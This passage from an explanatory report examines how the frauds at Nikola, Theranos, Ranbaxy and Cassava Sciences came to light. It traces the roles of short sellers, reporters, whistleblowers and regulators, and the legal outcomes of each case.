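The court records came from Milton's earlier ventures and from Nikola itself. In 2012 the trucking company Swift sued dHybrid, a firm Milton had founded to convert diesel engines to run partly on natural gas. Milton had told a prospective investor that dHybrid's contract with Swift was worth more than $250 million, but according to the agreement in the court file, it was worth $16 million. A would-be buyer of dHybrid also sued, alleging that the firm had misrepresented its test results. These lawsuits gave readers a reason to doubt Milton's word, although lawsuits like these give only one side's story and they could not show whether Nikola's truck worked.

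A third lawsuit directly concerned Nikola's research. In November 2019 Milton had announced a battery he called "the biggest advancement we have seen in the battery world". The technology belonged to ZapGo, a company Nikola planned to buy for $56.5 million. In March 2020 Nikola sued ZapGo for fraud. The complaint showed that a Nikola vice president had learned of ZapGo's false claims by December, but Milton was still promoting the battery on Twitter in February. Nikola never corrected the original announcement. From March, before the shares began trading under Nikola's name, anyone could have found the complaint without an inside source.

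Hindenburg checked several other claims with little or no inside help:

| Nikola's claim | Hindenburg's evidence | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| The headquarters roof has 3.5 megawatts of solar panels | Overhead pictures of a roof without panels | Google Earth |
| Nikola makes its own inverters, which convert battery power for the motors | Masking tape over the maker's label, and a text from a sales engineer at the supplier | Nikola's own video; another company |
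| A prototype goes from 0 to 60 miles an hour in under 5 seconds | More than 10 seconds on a stopwatch, with the truck already rolling at the start | Nikola's own video |
| Nikola can produce over 1,000 kilograms of hydrogen a day at its headquarters | Milton's later admission that the equipment for making it was not yet installed | An interview from July 2020 |

Nikola called the report a "hit job". In a longer reply on September 14, it conceded that the Nikola One was not built to drive on its own propulsion, but maintained that it had never said the truck in the video was doing so. Anderson had anticipated this defence, and knew that the video alone might not amount to fraud because it contained no explicit claim. Hindenburg Research answered in *We View Nikola’s Response As a Tacit Admission of Securities Fraud* that Nikola's caption had advertised a truck with 1,000 horsepower, even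 though the truck could not power itself.

### Lackey's $600,000

Besides supplying documents, Lackey ran an anonymous Twitter account, @nikolainsider, where he posted images and details that contradicted Milton. He also joined a whistleblower complaint to the SEC. Another whistleblower was Mike Shrout, the engineer who had been Milton's partner at dHybrid. Their lawyer, Mark Pugsley, told the story on Taxpayers Against Fraud's podcast *How Whistleblowers Exposed the Fraud of Trevor Milton, Nikola's Founder*. Hindenburg was a party to the same complaint, so the short seller was formally a whistleblower too.

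Lackey's financial arrangement with Hindenburg became public when he testified at Milton's trial in September 2022. He had given Hindenburg information in exchange for a share of its profits, and had received $600,000, according to Bloomberg News' *Nikola Whistleblower Made $600,000 Off Short Sale, Jury Told*. He also stood to receive part of any SEC award. Lackey acknowledged that he "did ultimately receive that money" after Milton's lawyer reminded him that he had once denied using his knowledge to make money.

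The deal spared Lackey the long wait for an SEC award, because Hindenburg could pay as soon as it had closed a profitable trade, whatever the government decided. Nikola eventually agreed to pay a $125 million penalty, which could in theory bring the whole group between $12.5 million and $37.5 million, but the company filed for bankruptcy in February 2025.

The prospect of profiting from a fall in the share price also gave Lackey a reason to make the evidence sound as damaging as possible. Readers in September 2020 could not have known that a source for the report would profit this way, because Hindenburg had disclosed only that it, its clients or its affiliates might. But much of Lackey's information could be checked against photographs, videos and other people's accounts, which was a safeguard against exaggeration. Prosecutors trusted him enough to make him a key witness, and the jury convicted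 Milton after hearing about Lackey's financial interest.

The insiders known to have helped expose Nikola had little to lose there. Lackey was a contractor, Shrout had fallen out of an earlier business, and the author of the text messages had already left. But a former employee told Hindenburg that Nikola had sent all former staff a legal warning not to discuss the company. People who still worked there were more cautious. Elizabeth Fretheim, then head of business development, testified that Milton's statements about hydrogen on a July 2020 podcast made her feel sick because investors might rely on them. She had not wanted to contradict him in front of customers.

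Engineers, a news agency and a short seller all helped expose Nikola, so it is misleading to credit the short seller alone. The engineers had the facts first, Bloomberg published first, and Hindenburg published the evidence that brought down the share price. Bloomberg's story caught Hindenburg's attention, and informants gave Hindenburg documents it could not have found in public. A researcher who has to record one detector for each fraud could defensibly choose any of the three, and the choice would affect who appears to catch fraud.

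Bloomberg and Hindenburg both relied on people who had worked on the first prototype, possibly the same people, so an investor should not have treated their agreement about the 2016 truck as fully independent confirmation. The road test and the satellite pictures were more valuable in this respect, because the informants' motives could not have affected the results.

### A conviction, then a pardon

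Nikola's shares fell about 24% in the two days after Hindenburg published, and Milton resigned on September 20. By November, the company had disclosed an SEC investigation and grand jury subpoenas from the Department of Justice. The punishments took much longer, and the government later reversed some of them:

- **July 2021:** The SEC sued Milton, and federal prosecutors charged him with fraud.
- **December 2021:** Nikola agreed to the $125 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC's *Nikola Corporation to Pay $125 Million to Resolve Fraud Charges* (2021).
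- **October 2022:** A jury found Milton guilty.
- **December 2023:** A judge sentenced him to four years in prison.
- **March 2025:** President Trump pardoned him. The pardon could wipe out hundreds of millions of dollars in restitution to investors, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune.
- **September 2025:** The SEC dropped its own case against Milton "with prejudice", which means that it cannot bring the case again. It said only that it was exercising its discretion.

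The pardon and the dismissal changed Milton's legal situation but provided no evidence that the Nikola One had worked. Milton had told Bloomberg that the truck never ran under its own power, and Nikola had conceded much the same in its reply to Hindenburg. Those admissions and the trial evidence are a better basis for judging Hindenburg's accuracy. The pardon and dismissal matter more for deterrence, since founders tempted to fake a demonstration may reasonably expect to get away with more.

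### Did the listing make people look?

The false claim about the Nikola One went unexposed for 42 months while Nikola was private, but for only 13 days after its shares began trading under its own name. Hindenburg's report followed within three months. The listing probably made Nikola worth investigating, both for short sellers and for reporters, who now had a $34 billion company to write about.

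VectoIQ's shares were already trading when it announced the merger in March 2020, so a determined short seller could in principle have bet against Nikola through them. Measured from that announcement, Hindenburg took 191 days instead of 98. Milton was already concerned about short sellers the day before the announcement, when he emailed a director that winning over small investors "is what prevents the stock short selling". FreightWaves described his later attack on Bloomberg as his second on a national news outlet in three months, so reporters had started asking questions by the time of the merger announcement or soon after.

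Another possibility is that Milton was caught because his claims grew bolder. In February 2020 he announced a pickup truck, the Badger, and on June 9 he tweeted that a prototype existed, when Nikola had only sketches and computer images. The share price rose from $35 to $93 in the two trading days around his Badger announcements. Prosecutors say that he talked about the Badger more often once the shares were listed. Merging with a SPAC also freed him from the "quiet period" that restricts what executives can say around an ordinary public offering. Several of the claims that Hindenburg exposed most easily, including those involving the inverters and the acceleration video, date from July 2020.

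The listing gave Milton a reason to exaggerate and gave other people a reason to check his claims, and either could explain why he was exposed. But bolder claims after the listing can't explain why his oldest ones were exposed too. Bloomberg exposed a statement from 2016, and Hindenburg's best-known finding was about a video from 2018. The evidence against both had existed all along. Milton's later boasts made Hindenburg's report longer and probably more convincing, but the company's market value seems to better explain why anyone investigated.

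Much earlier, before the merger closed, VectoIQ's main shareholders and the firms that invested another $525 million could inspect Nikola's records, tour its buildings and question its engineers. They had far better access than Hindenburg ever did. According to the indictment, these investors had more accurate information than the public and were able to sell their shares at a profit while small investors were buying.

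## Theranos: a newspaper and former employees against a private company

Theranos never listed its shares, so nobody could have made a bet like Hindenburg's against it. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003, at age 19, and claimed to have a device that could run the full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a pricked finger. Theranos began selling tests to the public in late 2013, mostly at Walgreens pharmacies in Arizona. The following year, investors valued the company at about $9 billion.

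Some professional investors doubted Holmes. Venture capitalists who specialised in medical technology did not invest, either because she wouldn't meet them or because she lost interest once they asked hard questions. John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed Theranos, described their suspicions in a radio interview, Ritholtz's *Transcript* (2018). If Theranos had been listed, a few of these sceptics might have shorted it, and other investors would have seen the short interest rise. Because it was private, they could only decline to invest and complain. A short seller might have considered Walgreens instead, but it had put only $140 million into Theranos and had more than 8,000 stores, so losing the money would barely have moved its share price.

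### Warnings that went nowhere

The earliest known internal objection dates from late 2006. Theranos's chief financial officer had been taking potential investors to demonstrations for about eight months when he learned that the test result shown at the end was pre-recorded. He told Holmes that this had to stop, and she fired him, by Carreyrou's account.

By 2012 an army officer, Lieutenant Colonel Shoemaker, was objecting to Holmes's plan to try the device in Afghanistan without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He told the FDA and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates clinical laboratories, what he knew. CMS sent an inspector unannounced, but the public learned nothing from the visit.

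Insiders had much better evidence by early 2014. In proficiency testing, accredited organisations send clinical laboratories samples to test several times a year, and a laboratory passes if its results are close to the average of its peers. Theranos staff split some of these samples between the company's own device, the Edison, and other manufacturers' machines. The results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and prostate cancer, according to internal emails described in *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (Carreyrou, 2015). Former employees told Carreyrou that Theranos was routinely using Edisons for all four tests on patients' samples.

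Sunny Balwani, the company's president, wrote that the proficiency samples "should have never run on Edisons to begin with". Former employees said he ordered them to report only the results from the other machines. Federal rules require a laboratory to handle proficiency samples the same way it handles patients' samples.

Tyler Shultz, a young Theranos employee, took this to the authorities. His grandfather, the former Secretary of State George Shultz, sat on the company's board. In March 2014 Tyler wrote to New York State's public health laboratory under the alias Colin Ramirez, and an official replied that the practice sounded like "a form of PT cheating". The state received a formal complaint that April and forwarded it to CMS. The round-up *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos* (KFF Health News, 2016) records that Tyler also emailed Holmes on April 11. Balwani replied, belittling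 his grasp of mathematics, and Tyler resigned. His colleague Erika Cheung left the next day. According to the Tech Worker Handbook's *Erika Cheung — Theranos, 2015*, she had joined straight from college and watched quality-control checks fail repeatedly, and senior managers had shut her down when she complained.

CMS did not complete the inspection that found serious problems until November 2015. In the meantime, Theranos kept selling tests and raising money. Carreyrou told ProPublica in early 2016 that the company had raised at least $750 million, more than $600 million of it in 2014, which the Journal had worked out from regulatory filings.

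The detection lag was nearly nine years counting from the rigged demonstrations of 2006, or about two counting from the public launch. Carreyrou puts less weight on the early period because the first investors knew they were backing an attempt that might fail. The longer figure seems fairer, since an investor who is shown a fake result cannot judge the odds of an honest attempt.

### A tip at third hand

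In December 2014 the New Yorker published a mostly glowing profile of Holmes. Adam Clapper, a pathologist in Missouri, read it and wrote on his blog that he would be sceptical of Theranos "until proven otherwise". He had no connection to the company, but he knew why it is hard to run many tests on a drop of blood from a fingertip. The blood mixes with fluid from the surrounding tissue, which can distort the results. Different classes of test also need different instruments, so a single drop soon runs out.

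The post caught the attention of Richard Fuisz, a medical inventor and former neighbour of the Holmes family. He had lost a patent fight with Theranos and had an obvious grudge, but he had also just made contact with Adam Rosendorff, who had recently left as the company's laboratory director.

Clapper called Carreyrou early in 2015 because Carreyrou had impressed him a year earlier while reporting a series on Medicare fraud. Carreyrou had read the same profile and found parts of it odd, but Dark Daily reports that, by his own account, he would almost certainly have done nothing without the call. He took the idea to his editor, Mike Siconolfi, in the first half of February.

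At that point, Carreyrou had a story from Rosendorff that had passed through Fuisz and Clapper. He told Knowledge at Wharton that he knew Fuisz was biased and might have been warier of him if the story had not come from a former employee. After one long conversation with Rosendorff, he was convinced that Theranos was a fraud, and "it became a game of corroboration from there". He hid Rosendorff's identity until Rosendorff testified at Holmes's trial in 2021, then called him his "first and most important source", according to Dark Daily's *Former Wall Street Journal Reporter John Carreyrou Reveals Ex-Theranos CLIA Laboratory Director*.

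John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, questioned Theranos's lack of peer-reviewed research in a column in the Journal of the American Medical Association on February 17, 2015, as Keown recounts in *Meet the Professor Who Was the First to Question Theranos' Research* (2017). He was right to object, and he did so eight months before the Wall Street Journal. But he had no information from inside the company. A company can have a working device and publish nothing about it, so his column gave readers a reason to suspect Theranos but did not expose it.

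### Checking a device that nobody would hand over

Theranos did not let outsiders test its device properly. In 2010 a scientist at Johns Hopkins University asked Holmes to leave one in his laboratory for several months so he could compare it with his own equipment. She agreed but never sent it.

Carreyrou got around this by asking former staff how many of the 240 or so tests Theranos ran on its own technology, which they could answer without a device. One former senior employee put the figure at 15 in December 2014. The company ran about 60 more on conventional machines, after diluting the finger-prick blood to make up the volume, and about 130 on conventional machines with ordinary blood draws from the arm. Three other former employees agreed that the Edison handled only a small fraction of the tests.

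A reporter can more easily check how many tests a company runs on its own device than whether a thyroid test is accurate, and the number also put Theranos in an awkward position. In June 2015 its outside lawyer, David Boies, one of the best-known litigators in the United States, spent five hours at the Journal's offices with several colleagues. Carreyrou asked how many tests used the company's own device and whether Theranos used machines from firms such as Siemens. The lawyers answered that these were trade secrets. But Boies acknowledged to the Journal that Theranos was not yet using the device for every test, and called the move to doing so "a journey". While Carreyrou was reporting, the company also deleted a sentence on its website saying that many of its tests needed only a few drops of blood. Its general counsel, Heather King, said the change was for "marketing accuracy".

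Theranos's website advertised the full range of tests from a few drops of blood, but Boies, the company's own lawyer, conceded that this was a goal. Readers could see the discrepancy without having to trust an anonymous source. Holmes later admitted in court that Theranos had run only about a dozen finger-prick tests on its device.

Carreyrou found it harder to show that the results were wrong. The split proficiency samples were his best evidence, because both machines had tested the same blood. Theranos confirmed the discrepancies but said that preservatives in such samples could interfere with its technology. That explanation could not apply to patients' own blood, so Carreyrou went to Arizona to find people who had repeated their tests elsewhere. A doctor in Phoenix described a patient whose potassium was close to the critical level at Theranos and normal at another laboratory three days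 later. An estate agent went to an emergency room after Theranos reported abnormal glucose, calcium and liver enzymes, and the hospital found nothing wrong.

King called these "a handful of patient anecdotes", and her objection had some merit. Blood changes over a few days, and Carreyrou could not know how many customers had received correct results. The estate agent's blood had also come from a vein in her arm, so her case suggested a badly run laboratory but revealed little about the finger-prick technology.

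Better comparisons came after publication. Fortune (2015) reported that Jean-Louis Gassée, a former Apple executive who needs regular blood tests, had got significantly different results from Stanford's laboratory and then a Walgreens, and had repeated both tests the next day. *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults* compared Theranos with the two biggest US laboratory companies on 22 common tests in 60 healthy people. A pathologist who reviewed the study for Fortune (2016) saw evidence that Theranos was less precise and accurate, though he wished the researchers had also used a reference laboratory. Until mid-2015 patients in Arizona needed a doctor's order for a blood test, but a sceptical doctor with a little money could have run a small version of this study in 2014.

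The insiders agreed with each other, but they had been colleagues and may have shared the same suspicions. Carreyrou needed the emails because people had written them before any reporter was involved. Rosendorff's testimony shows the challenges that a case resting on him alone might have faced. Holmes's lawyers produced a November 2014 email in which Rosendorff told a colleague that he knew of only one obviously incorrect result sent to a patient. They also suggested that he had hoped to profit from a whistleblower suit when he forwarded more than 150 company emails to his personal account. He denied that motive.

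### Pressure on the sources

After the June meeting, Boies's firm sent the Journal a letter demanding that it return or destroy the trade secrets Carreyrou had obtained. The firm then sent a longer letter, about 26 pages, that attacked his integrity and threatened a lawsuit. The lawyers also pursued the people they suspected of talking to him. A confidentiality claim is more effective than a libel claim against former employees because it can succeed even if what they said is true.

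Three days after the meeting, a man got out of a black SUV outside Cheung's new workplace and handed her a letter signed by Boies that threatened her with a lawsuit. The envelope was addressed to a colleague's house, where she had been staying for less than two weeks. Even her mother didn't know she was there. Carreyrou concluded that somebody must have followed her. He told Marketplace, in *How Theranos, a Silicon Valley star, came tumbling down* (2018), that Theranos had "very likely" hired private investigators to follow several of his sources.

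Two of the firm's lawyers surprised Shultz at his grandfather's house with documents for him to sign. They wanted him to admit talking to the Journal and to name its other sources. Carreyrou says one lawyer threatened to bankrupt Shultz's whole family. His grandfather sided with Holmes. Shultz refused to sign for months, while he and his parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers, according to Journal reporting that Techdirt quoted in *Theranos's Insane Campaign To Punish Whistleblower* (2016).

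The Journal gave Theranos details of the doctors and patients in the story so that the company could respond, but this also made some sources easier to find. Balwani flew to Phoenix and pressed the doctors to sign statements saying that the newspaper had misrepresented them. Two people signed. Dr Adrienne Stewart refused, even though Balwani threatened to smear her.

Holmes also went to Rupert Murdoch, executive chairman of the Journal's parent company, who had invested $125 million in Theranos and eventually lost about $121 million of it. She raised the story when he visited her offices, emailed him in September, and met him on September 30. Asked at her trial whether she had wanted Murdoch to quash the story, she answered, "I did", as O'Brien reports in *Elizabeth Holmes testifies she reached out to Rupert Murdoch*. Murdoch told her that he trusted his editors.

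The article ran on October 15, 2015. By the team's count in *How they did it* (2016), the Journal had been working on the story for ten months. By then Carreyrou had enough documents and witnesses that he could lose one or two and still publish, and Siconolfi had backed him throughout. He was also lucky that Shultz's family could pay $400,000 in legal fees, which few people in their first job could afford, and that Murdoch was rich enough to treat $125 million as a minor loss. A smaller newspaper, or one whose owner had more of his fortune in Theranos, might well have dropped the investigation in July.

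### From an article to proof

A reader of the Journal that morning could not be sure who was right. Theranos denied the story, and Holmes went on television to defend the company. Roger Parloff, whose June 2014 *Fortune* cover story had helped make her famous, found the Journal's article "deeply disturbing", but he still framed the allegations as a question in *Are the Wall Street Journal's allegations about Theranos true?* (Parloff, 2015).

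Regulators could enter the laboratory and read its records. The FDA had already inspected Theranos in late August and September and decided that the tiny vials for finger-prick blood were medical devices that needed its clearance and did not have it. Under pressure from the agency, the company stopped using the vials for every test except one for herpes.

Cheung complained to CMS about the laboratory. In its letter to Theranos, CMS described the inspection that autumn as a "recertification and complaint survey", which suggests that the laboratory was due for a check anyway. In January 2016 the agency warned that the laboratory's practices "pose immediate jeopardy to patient safety" (Fortune, 2016). Theranos later voided two years of Edison results, and in July CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate, according to RAPS's *Democrats Tell FDA, CMS to Hand Over Theranos Data*. Theranos pointed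 out in a statement that the inspectors had made no finding on the alleged cheating in proficiency tests, which Shultz had reported to New York.

Walgreens's decisions give a rough measure of the effects of the article and the inspection. After the article, Walgreens froze plans to expand but kept about 40 Theranos sites open in its stores. After the CMS warning, it immediately closed the Palo Alto site and barred Theranos from sending samples from the Arizona stores to the laboratory that had failed the inspection. It ended the partnership later in 2016.

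The SEC opened its investigation after the Journal's reporting and brought charges on March 14, 2018. It alleged lies that Carreyrou's first article had not covered. Theranos had falsely told investors that the US military was using its technology on the battlefield in Afghanistan. It had also told them that it would take in more than $100 million in 2014, when its revenue was a little over $100,000. Investigators can subpoena a private company's accounts, which reporters usually can't get. Holmes and the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In a separate criminal case, a jury convicted her on four counts and a judge sentenced her to 11 years in prison, according to KQED's *Elizabeth Holmes Sentenced to 11 Years in Prison for Theranos Fraud*.

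The press alone would probably have damaged Theranos without stopping it. The company could have kept denying the story for as long as Walgreens sent it customers. But regulators had chances in 2012 and 2014, and did not bring the problems into the open either time. Holmes's lawyers later argued that Carreyrou had prodded his sources to contact regulators and may have biased the findings. If he did encourage them, the newspaper deserves some credit for the inspection too, and his encouragement would not make the laboratory's records any less damning. Carreyrou thinks exposure was only a matter of time, and he may be right. But the original plan was to offer the tests in all of Walgreens' US stores, so another year's delay could have sent bad results to far more patients.

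### The reporters who came earlier

Before October 2015 the press mostly helped Theranos. Parloff's cover story said that the company offered 200 tests "all without the need of a syringe", which he later called a "whopping false statement" in Fortune (2015). Holmes also said that Johns Hopkins had validated her technology, a claim that one call to the university would have corrected. She based it on a two-page letter that summarised a meeting and expressly stated that it was not an endorsement.

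Carreyrou is forgiving of his fellow journalists and has asked how far a writer is to blame when the subject is lying. Some of them had doubts. In WGBH's *Reporter's Notebook* (2018), a health reporter describes visiting a Theranos site at a Walgreens in the autumn of 2014 and calling several laboratory experts. A company lawyer assured her that "significantly more than 50 percent" of the tests used a finger prick. She could not verify this, so she cancelled her feature. The New Yorker profile appeared a month later. Charles Ornstein of ProPublica had also heard from somebody whose Theranos results did not match another laboratory's.

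Editors can print an admiring profile based on an interview, but they need proof before they accuse a company of fraud. Reporters who doubted Holmes therefore often had nothing they could print. Investors who read the coverage saw near-unanimous praise and had no way to know about the cancelled stories. Even a large amount of favourable press was very weak evidence that the technology worked.

Benjamin Mazer, a pathologist at Yale, argues that the coverage would have been more sceptical if journalists had consulted people in his field. Clapper became suspicious after reading one magazine article, and nobody had called him. Pathologists could not have proved that Theranos was lying, and neither could Ioannidis. But a reporter doesn't need proof of fraud to quote an expert who thinks a claim is implausible. If Parloff's cover story had included such a quote, some of the 2014 investors might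 have asked to see the data.

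## Drug makers: employees and outside scientists who challenged the data

The pathologists who doubted Theranos had almost no data to examine. Drug makers must produce a great deal, because the FDA requires test results before they can sell a medicine in the United States. An employee with access to the files can compare what the company told the regulator with what its laboratories recorded. Dinesh Thakur did this at Ranbaxy Laboratories, then India's largest drug maker.

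### Ranbaxy's internal audit

Ranbaxy sold generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of brand-name medicines. A generic's maker doesn't have to repeat the large trials that showed the original drug to be effective, but it must show bioequivalence, meaning that its version delivers the same amount of the drug into the blood at about the same rate. It must also test stability, or how well the pills keep their strength and purity until they expire. A company that claims such results without running the tests is overstating its research.

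In August 2004 Ranbaxy's head of research, Rajinder Kumar, showed Thakur a letter from the World Health Organization (WHO) about a contractor that had run clinical tests of the company's AIDS drugs. Results from different patients, which should have varied, were identical. Eban (2013) reports in *Dirty medicine* that Kumar told Thakur to put his other work aside and check every product in every market.

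Thakur gave each of his project managers a region and asked them to compare Ranbaxy's own data with its claims to the regulators there. After ten days, they had enough for a preliminary report. Brazil had approved 163 Ranbaxy products since 2000, and the company had fully and accurately tested eight of them. Elsewhere it had submitted data from other products or other countries, or data that did not exist. Somebody told the team that officials had forged a procedure document and left it overnight in a steam room to make it look old.

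By Thakur's account, the audit was quick because senior managers already knew about much of this. A drug application also puts the company's claims in writing, and the laboratory should have the matching data, so the gaps were obvious once somebody with authority asked for both.

Kathy Spreen, a physician in Ranbaxy's US office, became suspicious without seeing the underlying data. While preparing slides on a diabetes drug, she noticed that its concentration in the blood perfectly matched that of the brand-name drug. She was impressed until she saw the same perfect match for an acne drug, Sotret. Even two batches of one drug from one factory give slightly different results, so she began asking colleagues in India for the data. They kept promising to send it but never did.

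Late in 2004 Kumar told five members of the board's scientific committee that more than 200 products in more than 40 countries relied partly on fabricated data. He proposed withdrawing the affected drugs and informing the regulators. The directors were mostly silent, and he resigned within two days. The directors should not have been surprised, because outside consultants had identified faults in the company's stability testing in 2003 (Florence, Luce and colleagues, 2013, *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*).

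Thakur lost his protector when Kumar left. The company's auditors spent ten weeks examining his department, and then the company accused him of looking at pornography at work. He says its computer staff planted the evidence. He resigned in April 2005.

### Why Thakur waited almost eight years

That August, Thakur wrote to regulators in several countries under a pseudonym, posing as a Ranbaxy scientist with poor English. When nobody replied, he wrote to the FDA's commissioner, and an official arranged a telephone call. Ten days after the call, the agency announced that it had approved another Ranbaxy AIDS drug.

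The FDA had found Thakur credible, and in October 2005 it requested urgent inspections of Ranbaxy's plants. But it followed its usual practice for foreign factories and gave the company almost three months' notice. Former colleagues told Thakur that senior managers had moved into two of the plants and were producing documents for the inspectors to find.

The inspectors found serious problems anyway. To test stability, a company keeps samples in a chamber at a set temperature and humidity and tests them at fixed intervals, such as three, six and nine months. At the Paonta Sahib plant, inspectors found hundreds of samples in refrigerators, and the logbooks did not identify them. Ranbaxy's later corrections showed that it had often run the tests for different intervals on the same day or within a few days. In 2008 inspectors at another unit of the plant found manufacturing records signed by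 employees who had not been there on the dates shown. The FDA (2009) listed these findings in a letter to the chief executive.

Testing the pills in a laboratory would have been a much weaker way to catch Ranbaxy. The company checked 129 of the refrigerated samples and reported that all met their specifications, although all 171 test reports for those samples had wrong dates. Ranbaxy had an obvious interest in that result, but the FDA's commissioner also defended leaving the drugs on sale in 2008 because the agency's own samples had passed. That claim was not quite true, since the FDA had found that Sotret broke down well before its expiry date.

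Thakur did not have a lawyer until 2007. Armed investigators searched Ranbaxy's US headquarters that February, and in April he filed a qui tam suit. The suit remained under seal until the case ended, so his allegations stayed secret even while prosecutors used them. The public learned the rough outlines of the fraud in July 2008, almost four years after Thakur's own audit, when the Justice Department asked a court to make Ranbaxy hand over its consultants' audits. In September 2008 the FDA blocked imports of 30 Ranbaxy products, including 11 that the agency had approved since Thakur first contacted it.

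Negotiation took up most of the remaining years. The FDA sent Ranbaxy a draft settlement of the regulatory case in August 2010, and the company's lawyers took six months to answer. The final version, filed in January 2012, cited backdated tests and results for samples that had never existed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*. The criminal case took another 16 months.

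Some of this caution was reasonable. An FDA agent told Thakur that proving even half of his allegations would bring down the company, and that it would be a crime to lose on a technicality. But the agency was also under pressure to approve cheap generics. In November 2011 it let Ranbaxy sell the first generic version of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, from an American plant that was not under investigation. Ranbaxy sold $600 million of it in six months, more than the penalty it eventually paid, so the company had little reason to hurry.

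On May 13, 2013, Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven felonies and agreed to pay $500 million, made up of $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims. The authorities charged no executives. Thakur received about $48.6 million, or 21% of the federal government's $231.8 million share of the civil settlement. That percentage is within the usual range for a qui tam suit.

Ranbaxy admitted selling adulterated drugs from two plants, failing to report problems, and making false statements about its stability tests. It did not plead guilty to inventing data in 40 countries. The evidence for that larger fraud comes from the company's internal documents and former employees, and it is strong because Kumar and Thakur wrote much of it for their own bosses before either had any prospect of a reward.

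### Cassava and the suspicious images

The scientists who challenged Cassava Sciences had no such documents. Cassava, a listed company in Texas, was developing an Alzheimer's drug called simufilam. In September 2020 it announced that patients who took the drug for 28 days had improved on every biomarker it measured (biomarkers are measurable signs of disease, such as protein levels). It also reported that cognition had improved by up to 46% compared with a placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Cassava, former execs ink SEC deal to resolve allegations*. Cassava then raised $260 million (Cooley PubCo, 2024).

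Much of the science behind simufilam came from Hoau-Yan Wang, a professor at the City University of New York (CUNY) who had helped discover the drug. In August 2021 a lawyer petitioned the FDA to halt the simufilam trials for clients who had shorted Cassava's stock. The petition relied on work by Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist who had found suspicious images in Wang's papers. Schrag's later investigations are a main subject of Piller's *Doctored*.

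Most of the images were western blots, which biologists use to compare the amount of a protein in different samples. A scientist runs the samples through a gel that separates proteins by size, then treats the result so that the protein of interest shows up as a band, which is darker when there is more protein. Real bands are slightly irregular, with specks and smudges around them, so two separate samples should never produce identical bands.

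An image analyst looks for matches that should not exist. She enlarges the picture, increases the contrast, and lays one band over another, sometimes after flipping it. She also looks for sudden straight edges in the background, where somebody may have pasted in a band. Spreen distrusted Ranbaxy's perfect curves for the same reason that an analyst distrusts matching bands: real measurements vary, and people who make up data often copy existing data.

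Anyone can check the images in a published paper for signs of manipulation without an insider, a laboratory or the company's cooperation. But the method has serious limits. Journals compress images, which can create misleading patterns. An author may paste in the wrong picture by mistake, and even a clear case of copying does not reveal who did it. The analyst needs the original image to settle such questions. The analyst will also miss a careful forger who runs a real gel with the wrong samples, because the picture will look normal.

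The FDA refused the petition in February 2022 because a citizen petition is not a way to request an investigation. The agency did not rule on whether the data were sound, so the refusal was not a finding for either Cassava or its critics.

Scientific journals reached different conclusions. *PLOS ONE* retracted five of Wang's papers in March 2022 over concerns about data integrity, and Akst records that he already had one other retraction and expressions of concern on three other papers. But BioSpace's *Journal Clears Cassava of Data Manipulation Charges, Citing Lack of Evidence* reports that, according to Cassava, the journal that had published a 2020 paper on simufilam found no evidence to support the claims of manipulation.

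CUNY was better placed to settle the matter because it could ask Wang for his notebooks, but he did not give its investigators "even a single datum or notebook", according to a leaked report quoted by Inside Higher Ed. The investigators found "egregious misconduct" and evidence highly suggestive of deliberate fraud. Science Integrity Digest's *Investigation finds ‘egregious misconduct’ by CUNY scientist* (2023) explains that they could not prove anyone had manipulated the images without the originals. In 2025 the university concluded that it could not prove misconduct, according to the encyclopedia entry *Hoau-Yan Wang*.

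### The settlement, the failed trial and the dropped charges

The strongest evidence about Cassava's 2020 announcement came from the SEC and did not depend on the images in Wang's papers. In a blinded trial, the people who analyse the samples don't know which patients took the drug, so they can't favour it. The SEC (2024) found that Wang had received information that let him identify about a third of the patients, and that he then altered the results so that the drug appeared to cause dramatic improvements.

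The SEC also alleged that the company based its claim about memory on a subset of patients whom Lindsay Burns, a senior executive, had hand-picked. The full set of patients showed no measurable improvement in episodic memory, the kind people use to recall events.

An outsider could not have seen either problem in the press release, because the evidence was in trial records that the SEC could demand and Schrag could not. The petition still seems to have been useful. Dykema (2025), the law firm that defended Wang, says that it prompted investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), CUNY and the FBI.

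Cassava agreed to pay $40 million, about 15% of what it had raised after the announcement. Burns, Wang and the former chief executive, Remi Barbier, paid much smaller penalties. None of them admitted or denied the allegations. Cassava Sciences (2024) described the charges against it and its former executives as negligence-based, meaning that the SEC did not accuse them of intending to deceive.

Two months later, simufilam failed its late-stage trial. The Hospitalist wrote that the drug "didn't do anything for Alzheimer's disease". Cassava abandoned it as an Alzheimer's treatment in 2025. The short sellers were right about the drug's prospects, but its failure was weak evidence of fraud, since most Alzheimer's drugs fail in trials, including those backed by honest data.

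Prosecutors charged Wang in June 2024 with defrauding the government, alleging that he had manipulated images in papers and in applications for NIH grants worth about $16 million. Lawyers who work on such cases told Retraction Watch that scientists seldom face criminal charges even when investigators find manipulated data (*‘Rare’ criminal charges for data manipulation in Cassava case*, 2024).

The case ended in October 2025, after the court had chosen a jury. The Justice Department asked to dismiss it "in the interests of justice", and Jaeger reports that the judge agreed on October 23. Prosecutors can never bring the same charges again. The department did not explain further, but Dykema points to two problems. The judge had limited what the government's image expert could tell the jury, and prosecutors had failed to disclose a CUNY report that the firm describes as finding no misconduct.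 Neither the dismissal nor CUNY's inability to prove misconduct is a finding that the images were genuine, so Dykema goes too far in calling the outcome a complete vindication. In February 2026 Cassava said that the department had also closed its investigation of the company, according to Reuters.

Simufilam did not work in its late-stage trial. Officials also made detailed findings that Cassava misreported the earlier trial, though these were never tested in court. The allegation that started the affair, that Wang faked the images, remains unproven, and the case that cost Cassava $40 million concerned different data.

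In 2022 Cassava sued four other scientists who had shorted its shares and used social media and a website to accuse it of fraud. A judge dismissed much of the case in March 2024, and Cassava sued them again the next month. Cohen reports that it gave up only after prosecutors charged Wang. By then the four had been defendants for about two years.

### Brook Jackson and the vaccine trial

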